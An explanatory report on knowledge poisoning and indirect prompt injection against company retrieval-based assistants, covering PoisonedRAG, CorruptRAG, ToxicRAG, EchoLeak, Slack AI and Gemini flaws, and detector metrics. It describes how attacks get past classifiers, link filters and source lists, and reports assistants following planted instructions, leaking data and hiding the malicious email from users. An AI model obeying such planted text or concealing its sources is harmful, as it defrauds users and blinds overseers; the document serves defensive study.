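# Poisoned documents and indirect prompt injection in company AI assistants: how they steer answers and how well monitoring catches them

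## How a company assistant retrieves text, and who can write that text

A company AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a chat program that uses the company's own documents, emails and databases to answer employees' questions and sometimes carry out tasks for them. It is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's training ended before last week's invoices existed, so the assistant has to look them up. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant pieces of stored text and the system gives them to the model together with the question.

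This makes the answers depend on whoever wrote the stored text, who is usually a colleague but can also be a stranger who sent an email. Security researchers worry about two attacks in particular. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants documents containing false claims so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose, called the target answer. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions, and the model follows them while working for a user who never gave them. Retrieval contamination is the wider term for either kind of attacker-written text in the material a system retrieves.

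### One request, from question to answer

In an invented example, an employee at a furniture maker asks the firm's purchasing assistant which bank account to use when paying a supplier, Northgate Timber. The correct account ends in 2210. The assistant can search contracts, invoices and a shared mailbox.

A company assistant's documents are mostly processed before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, short pieces that the system can retrieve separately. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced RAG, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors in a form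 that allows fast search.

When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system scores each passage *p* against the question *q* by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

s(q, p) = q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Lewis and colleagues used this inner product. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which divides the same sum by the lengths of the two vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the employee's question becomes (0.6, 0.8). A passage about Northgate's bank details at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage about the office car park at (0.96, −0.28) scores about 0.35. The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages.

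The formula measures only closeness of topic, not truth or authorship, so a fraudster's notice about Northgate's bank account can score as well as Northgate's own.

In the purchasing case, *k* is five. The search returns four genuine passages (an extract from the Northgate contract, two old invoices and a colleague's note about delivery dates) and an attacker's email claiming that Northgate now takes payment at an account ending in 7745.

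The system now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers: the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question and the five passages. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and passage directly ("we simply concatenate them"). Their model read one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later arrangement in which the model gets all *k* passages together, so it reads the attacker's email alongside the contract.

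The model may answer at this point, or it may call a tool, such as a lookup in the payments database, by producing text that the surrounding software recognises as a request. The software runs the tool and adds its output to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, treat tool output as the more dangerous place for planted text, because it often describes what should happen next. An attacker who can influence that output may be able to redirect the assistant's actions as well as alter its words.

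Lewis and colleagues counted it as a strength of RAG that replacing the index updates what the system can answer, with no retraining. For the same reason, any attacker who can add a passage to the index can change an answer without modifying the model.

### Why instructions and data reach the model together

Developers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, for example, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database engine never interprets the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside a model "there is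 only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model may treat the line as part of its task.

Shbita, Hind and colleagues point out in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) that every token in the context passes through the same attention mechanism, the operation that weighs earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. Nothing built into that mechanism separates an employee's request from a sentence in a retrieved email. Developers can put markers around the email and add a warning that it is only data, but these are also tokens. In Alpay and Alpay's algebraic account, markers add rows to the matrix that represents the input but do not force the influence of untrusted tokens on the output to zero. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language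 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

A model need not follow every instruction in its context, because training can teach it to separate instructions from data. Shbita and colleagues wrapped each in blocks marked by reserved tokens, which ordinary text cannot imitate, and trained two small models to act only on instructions that a separate execution block pointed to. On two collections of indirect injection attacks, the success rate fell from 53–100% to 0.02–5.6%. This large improvement counts somewhat against the more pessimistic readings of David C's argument. But the separation is still a learned tendency that engineers have to measure attack by attack, and it lacks the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

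### Who can write to each source

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic description of it. They noted that people had until then assumed that a model's attacker was the person typing to it. They showed that an outsider with no access to the system could place instructions wherever the system was likely to fetch text. An attacker can do this passively, by publishing a web page, social media post or code repository and waiting for a search to find it, perhaps using search-engine tricks to raise its ranking. The attacker can also deliver the text actively, by emailing it to the victim's assistant.

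In a company the list of possible authors is longer than most employees would guess.

| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Inboxes and shared mailboxes | Anyone who has the address |
| Invoices, contracts, supplier portals | Suppliers, and intruders in a supplier's systems |
| Web pages | Site owners; on open wikis and forums, almost any visitor |
| Support tickets, reviews, web forms | Customers, and people posing as customers |
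| Shared drives and internal wikis | Employees, guests with editing rights, holders of compromised accounts |
| Tool outputs | Whoever writes the records that the tool returns |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool |

The tool descriptions in the last row are easy to overlook. A model reads these short descriptions to choose among tools, and Microsoft warns in a developer post (2025) that attackers can embed instructions in them, which it calls "tool poisoning".

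Planted text can be invisible to a person. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters, but adds that a plain text file also works. The attack by Zou and colleagues needs only a handful of short texts for each question, and they cite an earlier conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

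Some sources attract more suspicion than others. A system that records where its passages came from should be able to flag a stranger's email about bank details, but the same notice sent from a supplier's real mailbox by someone who stole the password would show a legitimate origin.

Researchers also set limits on the attacker, and their results hold only within those limits. Alpay and Alpay let the attacker write retrieved content and tool outputs, but not edit the system prompt or the defence's code, change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or training data, or access the running software. They also assume that the user's own request is harmless. Zou and colleagues set stricter limits. Their attacker cannot read the documents already in the collection or query the model. In their "black-box" setting, the attacker also cannot examine or query the retriever (the encoders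 and search step), while in their "white-box" setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. The white-box setting is plausible because companies often use public retrievers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, ships with one that anyone can download.

Some of these limits make the defender's position look better than it is. A dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, can question the assistant repeatedly and watch how the answers change.

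### False claims, planted instructions and hostile users

The attacker's email in the purchasing case could take two forms. As knowledge poisoning, it would read like ordinary business correspondence and say that Northgate Timber has changed banks and all payments now go to the account ending in 7745. As indirect prompt injection, it would contain a command to give the account ending in 7745, and mention no other, when asked about Northgate. Both forms aim for the same answer, but they work on the model differently. The false notice supplies evidence for a wrong answer, so a model that did exactly what its user asked could still repeat it. The command works only if the model treats a sentence in an email as an instruction to follow.

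Zou and colleagues argue that injected instructions are easier to detect than false claims, because a detector can look for text that contains commands, whereas a false claim looks like any other claim. Injected instructions can also do damage beyond the assistant's answer. For example, one could lead the assistant to forward the Northgate contract to an outside address, if the assistant has a tool that sends email.

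Knowledge poisoning and planted instructions sometimes overlap. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by the point in the pipeline where the attacker first acts, placing knowledge poisoning before retrieval and planted instructions after it. Several attacks that carry commands are still listed as poisoning, because the attacker first had to get the text into the collection.

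Xu and colleagues reasonably leave out attacks that involve only the user's own prompt. In these direct attacks, the attacker is the employee using the assistant, who types the hostile instruction, perhaps to get around a company rule. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim, and the assistant may act with the victim's access to files and mailboxes.

Microsoft calls direct prompt injection a user prompt injection attack (UPIA) and indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Its example of an XPIA is instructions hidden in a SharePoint file. People outside Microsoft also use the acronym XPIA. For example, the software developer Simon Willison used it when discussing EchoLeak, a data-theft flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross-prompt injection is unrelated to cross-prompt comparison, a defence that runs the model on altered versions of one prompt and compares the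 results.

### Measuring attacks and alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does or says what the attacker wanted. Papers differ in what they count as an attempt. Zou and colleagues count target questions, each with several planted texts, while Shbita and colleagues count individual adversarial prompts. Alpay and Alpay also run a harmless version of every attack and subtract the rate at which the forbidden output appears in those runs. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

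Evaluating detectors requires other measures. Suppose a detector gives each of ten passages a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The five attacks score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five harmless passages score 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a passage. At 0.5 it flags four of the five attacks, a detection rate of 80%, and one of the five harmless passages, a false-positive rate of 20%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

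| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless passage, so it measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. The attack has the higher score in 22 of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs here, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

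Detection rate and attack success rate can change independently. Suppose four of the five attacks would succeed against the undefended model, all except the one scoring 0.85. The attack success rate is then 80%. If the system deletes everything scoring above 0.5, only the attack at 0.30 gets through and succeeds, so the rate falls to 20%. If the attack at 0.30 had been the ineffective one instead, the success rate would have fallen to zero, though the detector would still have caught four of the five attacks.

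### Four views on defence

People who build and study these systems disagree about where the main effort should go. Some favour context-integrity checks, which test retrieved text or its origin before the model relies on it. Others favour response-distribution monitoring, which tracks how often a system gives each kind of answer or takes each kind of action and raises an alarm when the frequencies shift. A third group favours cross-prompt comparison, which reruns the model on altered prompts and treats an unexpected difference or match as a warning. A fourth group expects some planted text to get past any detector, so they rely on models trained to resist it and on permissions narrow enough that a successful attack can't do much harm.

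## How a false document changes an answer

A false document can change an assistant's answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then repeats its claim. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they designed the PoisonedRAG attack to meet both. Later work on knowledge poisoning builds on this attack.

### Two conditions, two pieces of text

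The retrieval condition is a matter of ranking. Since the system keeps only the *k* highest-scoring passages for a question *q*, a single planted passage *p* gets in whenever

s(q, p) > s₍ₖ₎

where s₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th highest score among the genuine passages. The attacker does not have to outscore every document the company owns, only the weakest one that would otherwise have made the list. A large collection is therefore less protection than it sounds.

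The generation condition is that the planted text must lead the model to the target answer. Zou and colleagues test this by giving a model only the question and the planted text, then checking whether it produces that answer. They reason that if a text works alone, it is more likely to work among other passages.

It can be hard to meet both conditions with a single piece of writing. A passage that only repeated the question would rank near the top but contain no answer, while a persuasive paragraph might not resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it. Zou and colleagues therefore build the passage P from two texts: S, which makes the passage rank highly, and I, which contains the false claim. They write this as P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means placing one text after the other.

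The attacker writes I first, using GPT-4 to produce about 30 words in support of the target answer, and tries again if the text fails the test above. This took between one and three attempts on average. The two versions of the attack differ only in S. In the black-box version, S is the target question, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. In the white-box version, a program starts from the question and uses the retriever's parameters to find word swaps that raise the similarity score. The swaps often turn S into gibberish and don't reliably improve the attack, perhaps because they sometimes damage the meaning.

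Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts of the black-box attack separately. The retrieval text, S, almost always reached the model but alone produced the target answer for only 2–6% of questions. The false paragraph, I, alone produced it for 57–100%, depending on the question set, and the two together did so for 91–99%. On one set, the false paragraph was similar enough to the questions to be retrieved without S.

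### What the original experiments found

The experiments used three public question sets. Natural Questions has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts, has 5.2 million. MS-MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. They then planted five passages per question in a system that retrieved five passages for each question.

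With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The attack still succeeded for 94–100% of questions against a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Its success rate fell to 52–72% against an agent that could search several times before answering.

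These headline figures need some care because the attacker planted five passages per question and the model was given only five, so it usually read nothing genuine. The rates therefore mostly show that an attacker can take over the search results. The scoring was also generous, counting an answer as a success if the target answer appeared anywhere in it. One GPT-4 answer counted because it credited the wrong composer "in an alternate universe", even though it then named the right one. When people checked the GPT-4 answers on Natural Questions, the black-box success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

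### One, two and three planted passages

The purchasing example shows what happens when genuine passages remain. Suppose that before the attack the question about Northgate Timber's account retrieves these five passages, with invented scores:

| Passage | Score | Account given |
|---|---|---|
| Extract from the Northgate contract | 0.93 | 2210 |
| March invoice | 0.90 | 2210 |
| January invoice | 0.89 | 2210 |
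| Colleague's note on delivery dates | 0.74 | none |
| Purchasing manual: confirm changed bank details by phone | 0.71 | none |

The fraudster's email about the account ending in 7745 scores 0.95 because its opening words are very close to the employee's question. It ranks first and displaces the manual page, the only passage with the instruction to ring Northgate. The model still receives all three passages with the correct account.

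A second planted email, scoring 0.94, pushes the delivery note out of the retrieved passages. A third, scoring 0.92, pushes out the January invoice, and now more passages contain the false account than the true one. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test, varying how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The last column of the table below gives the range of their black-box results across the three question sets, and the other columns describe the invented example.

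| Planted passages | Giving 7745 | Giving 2210 | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 44–54% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 64–76% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 78–84% |

Planting a majority of the retrieved passages clearly helps the attacker, but a single planted passage succeeded about half the time. One reason may be that often few of the other four passages are relevant to the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of 50 Natural Questions items in an uncontaminated system, where most items had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

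Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones, but the attack often still works. With 50 retrieved passages, about five of them planted, the black-box attack of Zou and colleagues succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) later re-ran the attack in *TRIS*, also retrieving 50 passages and planting five. With no defence in place, it succeeded for 87% of questions on HotpotQA, 67% on Natural Questions and 64% on MS-MARCO. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, and at least part of their test searched only a subset of Wikipedia, where fewer genuine passages compete with the planted ones. That may explain some of the gap between 41% and 87%.

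### Why later attacks need only one document

Planting five documents about one supplier takes work and might attract attention, so Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to one document per question. Under that limit, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52–83% of questions, depending on the model and question set. CorruptRAG, the attack Zhang and colleagues designed, succeeded for 84–98%.

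In CorruptRAG, the attacker words the false text as a correction that describes the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as current. This makes the genuine passages weaker evidence against the target answer. For example, three old documents giving account 2210 would normally be evidence against a fraudster's email that gives a different account. If the email explains that older documents will show the old account, those three documents are consistent with it.

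An experiment in the paper supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues added five texts stating the correct answer for each question and raised the number of retrieved passages to ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 1–17%, as expected for an attack that depends on outnumbering correct texts. CorruptRAG still succeeded 72–81% of the time, and its success rate also stayed similar as *k* rose from 5 to 30.

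The attack doesn't depend on a particular word. When Zhang and colleagues deleted each of four key terms in turn, it still succeeded at least 90% of the time. The text also doesn't look like an injected command. When they asked a model to pick out passages containing explicit instructions, it flagged 83–96% of planted commands but at most 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. This is good evidence for Zou and colleagues' view that false claims are harder to spot than instructions, at least for a detector that looks for instructions.

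The attacker must know the correct answer to dismiss it. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the system beforehand, which seems to conflict with their assumption that the attacker cannot query the model. For Northgate, the attacker would hardly need to ask, because anyone who has seen an old invoice knows the account number.

Genuine revisions have the same form as false ones. If Northgate really changed banks, its notice would mention the old account, say that it no longer applies and give the new one. Companies want their assistants to follow such notices, because a model that always relied on the older documents would send payments to closed accounts. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a notice is genuine, so someone has to check who sent it or confirm the change with Northgate.

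### AuthChain and ToxicRAG

Two further attacks give the correction better support. AuthChain (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-contained chain of evidence around the target answer and adds a sign of authority, such as an official report. ToxicRAG (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason for the change. Its text starts from the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and credits the new answer to several institutions. In the purchasing case, the email might attribute the old account's closure to a bank merger and list Northgate's auditors among those who had confirmed the new one. A language model writes the text, tests whether it produces the target answer when read alone, and revises it up to twice.

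Lu and colleagues compared ToxicRAG with earlier attacks, allowing each attack one document per question. They tested four small answering models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of the same three sets. CorruptRAG appears twice because it has one version that uses a fixed template and another that a language model rewrites into more natural prose. Each range shows the lowest and highest results across the four models.

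| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The broad pattern is believable. Documents that explain away the old answer did better than PoisonedRAG's bare claim in almost every case, and the more natural versions did best. The exact order of the top attacks is much less certain. Each figure comes from a single run, the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions, and ToxicRAG's documents could run to 220 words, with no control for length across the attacks. In a separate comparison of retrievers, Lu and colleagues ran ToxicRAG again on one of the models under what look like the same settings. It scored 71%, 70% and 56% on the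 three sets, compared with 88%, 80% and 62% in the main experiment. These differences are larger than most of ToxicRAG's leads over its strongest rival, which range from 0 to 11 percentage points.

The document collections were also tiny, especially for Natural Questions. Its index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, and almost half of the passages the model received were planted, many of them presumably for other questions. These conditions are very different from a company archive that contains one false email.

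The results on MS-MARCO, which has 9,139 genuine passages, are more informative. Under ToxicRAG, at least one planted document reached the model for only 66% of questions, yet the attack succeeded for 61–63%, so the model nearly always gave the target answer once it received a planted document. PoisonedRAG's documents reached the model for 88% of questions, but the attack succeeded for only 34–43%. A defender who judged the danger by how often planted text was retrieved or how highly it ranked would therefore have considered PoisonedRAG the greater threat, even though ToxicRAG succeeded more often.

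Lu and colleagues also raised *k* from 5 to 100 for ToxicRAG, AuthChain and the template version of CorruptRAG, and found that success changed differently for each attack. They offer no firm explanation, but note that very long contexts may have been cut off. The results for larger *k* on Natural Questions are also hard to interpret because 100 documents made up nearly half the index. Their test on HotpotQA collections of 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents may be a better guide to real systems. In that test, ToxicRAG's success varied less with collection size than CorruptRAG's did.

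### Poison that waits for a trigger

The attacks described so far each target one known question. In 2024, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues introduced Phantom. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses planted texts to influence the answers to any question that contains a trigger word. Those answers can become biased or harmful.

A trigger-based attack also works through the similarity score. The planted text ranks highly when the question contains the attacker's chosen signal and stays out of the results otherwise. If the trigger were "Northgate", the text could surface when an employee asked about Northgate's payment terms, delivery problems or contract renewal date. The attacker would not have to guess any of these questions. The assistant would behave normally when employees asked about other suppliers.

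This makes poisoning hard to find by testing the assistant, and the same is mostly true of attacks without a trigger word. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions of a system they had poisoned with the black-box attack. The system retrieved planted text for 0.3% of the questions, and none of the answers changed. A company that tested its assistant with general questions would probably have missed the poisoning.

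Researchers have studied this kind of attack more than defences against it. In their survey, Xu and colleagues count 31 of 64 attack papers that target future questions or stored records the attacker cannot list beforehand. These include papers on attacks that extract data as well as attacks that plant it. Only 2 of the survey's 56 defence papers address such targets.

### Company copilots and deleted documents

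Xu and colleagues group Phantom with ConfusedPilot, an attack on company copilots. In both, they write, the attacker plants documents containing commands or company-style instructions, which take effect when the assistant retrieves them.

Deleting a false document may not end the attack at once, because the assistant searches an index rather than the shared folder. If the index keeps its own copy of each passage, the assistant can still find the false text until the software next updates the index or someone removes the copy by hand. Stored answers or search results can also prolong the problem.

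Text that the assistant has already produced is harder to clean up. Suppose an employee copied the 7745 account into a payment memo and saved it on the shared drive. The system would index the memo as an internal document by a trusted colleague, and deleting the fraudster's email would not remove it. Some assistants also keep a memory of past tasks. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records in this memory, which can affect later searches, plans and actions. To clean up properly, a company would need to know which answers drew on the false document and where people had used them.

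### How closely the tests resemble a company

The researchers assume that the attacker knows the target question in advance. That is a fair assumption for supplier payments, because a fraudster can easily guess that someone will ask for Northgate's account number. It is weaker for questions that depend on internal projects or code names, which an outsider may never have heard of. The exact wording of the question doesn't matter much. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the passages, the black-box attack still succeeded for 79–93% of them.

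The test questions are mostly about public facts, such as who wrote a film's theme music. Models have often learned the answers in training, which sometimes protects them. In one of Zou and colleagues' failed attacks, the planted text mentioned the correct name of a chemical ion before replacing it with another, and GPT-3.5 still gave the correct name. A model won't have learned Northgate's bank account details in training, so in this respect the public tests may understate the risk to companies.

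Other features of the tests probably overstate the risk. The models in the experiments of Zou, Zhang and Lu received only the text of each passage, without its sender, date or access rights, whereas a company system can keep and use that information. Lu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can add a document, and leave open how many real deployments would allow it. The planted texts can also have telltale features, such as an opening that repeats the question, which may make detectors look more effective in tests than they would be in use. Attackers who mix a planted passage with genuine evidence would leave fewer signs for a detector to find.

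None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. Zou and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, Zhang and colleagues used nothing more advanced than GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues used only small models. A newer model might be quicker to flag that a notice of changed bank details should be confirmed by phone. But it would still need a way to tell a false notice from a real one, and if the only evidence is in the retrieved passages, greater capability may not help much.

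## How a planted instruction redirects an assistant

A planted instruction, like a false document, has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. But an attack that uses a planted instruction often also has to get data out of the company, which gives defenders more chances to notice it than they have with a false document.

### The five steps

Suppose the fraudster in the purchasing example wants Northgate Timber's contract prices, perhaps to sell to a competitor. The fraudster sends the shared mailbox an email about delivery dates (arrival). A week later an employee asks the assistant when Northgate will next deliver, and the search returns the email (retrieval). One line in the email is an instruction to look up the contract price and open a web page whose address ends with that price. The model treats this line as part of its task (acceptance), looks up the price and calls its web tool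 (action). The request reaches the fraudster's server, which records the address, including the price (outcome). The employee gets a correct delivery date and has no reason to suspect anything.

| Step | What happens | What a defender could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The attacker's text enters a mailbox, shared folder or web page | The sender or uploader, hidden formatting, wording that resembles a command |
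| Retrieval | The assistant finds or opens the text during an ordinary task | Which passages entered the context, for which question, and their origin |
| Acceptance | The model treats the text as a request | Nothing from outside; possibly internal signals, with access to the model |
| Action | The model calls a tool or alters its answer | Tool calls, links or images that don't fit the user's request |
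| Outcome | Data reaches the attacker, or the answer misleads the user | Outgoing requests, new emails or calendar entries; for a misleading answer, often nothing |

A company can inspect emails and uploads when they arrive, but it can't inspect a web page in advance because the page enters its systems only when the assistant opens it. The model's acceptance of the planted instruction is the hardest step to observe because it happens inside the model. A company that rents its model from a provider usually sees only the model's output text, so it has to infer acceptance from what the assistant does next.

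### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending an email. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, discovered it. Ravia (2025) explained the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

The attacker could send the email from any address. Microsoft's classifiers, programs trained to recognise injected instructions, should have stopped it before it reached the model. The researchers got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ordinary office email often tells its reader to do something, so a classifier has little to distinguish the attack from it.

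**Retrieval.** The user then had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email with many sections. Each was titled as a guide to a common topic, such as onboarding new employees or taking leave, and repeated the attack instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but if it splits the email into passages, the email can match many different questions. They found that the email surfaced for various topics, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

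The instructions told the reader to take the most sensitive information from the surrounding context. For Copilot, that could include the chat history and any company files it had fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company directs the model to data inside it.

The model wrote an answer containing an image, with the stolen information in the image's web address. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but its filter missed some of them. It caught the usual link format in Markdown, the formatting language of Copilot's answers, but not a less common one that puts the address on a separate line.

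Browsers load images automatically, so the user didn't have to click anything. Copilot's web page only allowed images from a list of sites, which did not include the attacker's server. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams address, and the service there would fetch any other address contained in the request. The stolen data therefore went from the browser through Teams to the attacker.

The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons. Copilot therefore left the email out of the sources listed under its answer, so a suspicious employee would have had nothing to check.

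A defender with the right logs could still have noticed that an outside email full of repeated text was among the passages retrieved for a question about leave, and that the answer contained an image nobody had requested. The employer would probably have struggled to spot the theft from its own network records, which would have shown a browser contacting a Microsoft address. Microsoft was much better placed to see the whole chain. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack.

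Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak attack, and Microsoft has fixed the flaw it used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the patch in May. The flaw became public in June. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), stated that the company had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers needed to do nothing and that nobody had exploited it. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also records no exploitation in the wild. Microsoft holds most of the evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw, so outsiders can't easily check.

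The attack got past four safeguards: the classifiers, the link filter, the image restriction and the list of sources. The link filter and the image restriction are conventional web security, and engineers can repair them without changing the model. But each repair blocks only one way for data to leave. Blocking the route through Teams, for example, would still have left a version of the attack that required the user to click a link.

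### Slack AI and the Gemini calendar flaw

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, so the threat came from insiders and stolen accounts. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel, which Slack AI could search even if the victim had never joined it. When the victim asked for an API key (a password used by software) that they had stored in a private message, Slack AI replied with a link inviting them to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker. Slack deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

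Miggo Security, another security company, described the Gemini flaw in January 2026. The attacker hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, where they had no effect until the victim asked Google's Gemini assistant an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the victim's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and told the victim that the time slot was free. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. This too was a demonstration, and Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. Writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on."

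### Watching for data on its way out

These attacks all need a way to send the data out, so a defender might focus more on the routes data can take than on how the attacker worded the instruction. *Silent Egress* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It tested an agent, a model that completes a task by making a series of tool calls, on web pages with instructions planted in the main text, title, metadata or links. Without defences, the agent sent data to the attacker's server in 88–89% of runs. It never contacted that server in 120 runs on harmless pages. The paper concludes that outgoing requests are a signal with very little noise.

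That conclusion is too optimistic for a company. The test counted only requests to the attacker's address, which the agent presumably had no reason to contact unless a planted instruction supplied it. Defenders don't know that address in advance and have to pick it out from the legitimate sites an assistant visits. Attacks can also use legitimate services. EchoLeak's first outgoing request went to Microsoft Teams, and the Gemini attack delivered its data through a calendar event. The paper also tested only one small model, with 7 billion parameters.

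### How much the model matters

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, ran the same attack on a wide range of models. They built an agent that could open web pages and search an internal knowledge base containing a secret about an invented "Project Alpha". They then added instructions to a blog post in white text on a white background and had the agent summarise the post.

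The instructions were for the agent to find the secret, insert it into a web address and open that address. The agent needed no email tool or permission to upload files. Opening a web page sends its address, in this case including the secret, to the server, so a tool that appears only to read can also leak data.

The researchers combined 89 attack templates with 12 variations (the original wording and 11 alterations) to make 1,068 attempts per model. They tried each attempt once, with no defence except the model's own resistance. The results varied enormously:

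| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |

More than half of the models leaked the secret in under 2% of attempts. Size didn't explain the differences. The larger Hermes 4 model leaked less often than the smaller one (0.1% versus 6.0%), while the larger Qwen3 model leaked more often than the smaller one (28.3% versus 8.2%).

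Simple attacks worked best. The original wording succeeded more than 12% of the time across all the models. Most alterations lowered that rate, especially translating the instructions into binary code or emoji. Some of the most successful templates had been public since at least 2023. Rall and colleagues argue that altered wording would be more useful against systems with filters. This is plausible, but they didn't test any filters.

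They attribute the strong results of OpenAI's models to training that ranks instructions by their source. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a model that resisted the planted instruction from one that tried to follow it and failed. Leaking the secret requires several correct operations, and a small model may get one wrong, in which case a more capable successor could score worse.

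The success rates also don't estimate a company's risk. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would have to get the page into the search results. But a real attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to how well the newest ones resist these attacks.

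Unprotected systems were still easy to attack in 2026. In August, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reported a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email took over a summariser every time. The summariser had no guardrails, so the result doesn't show how well commercial products resist such attacks.

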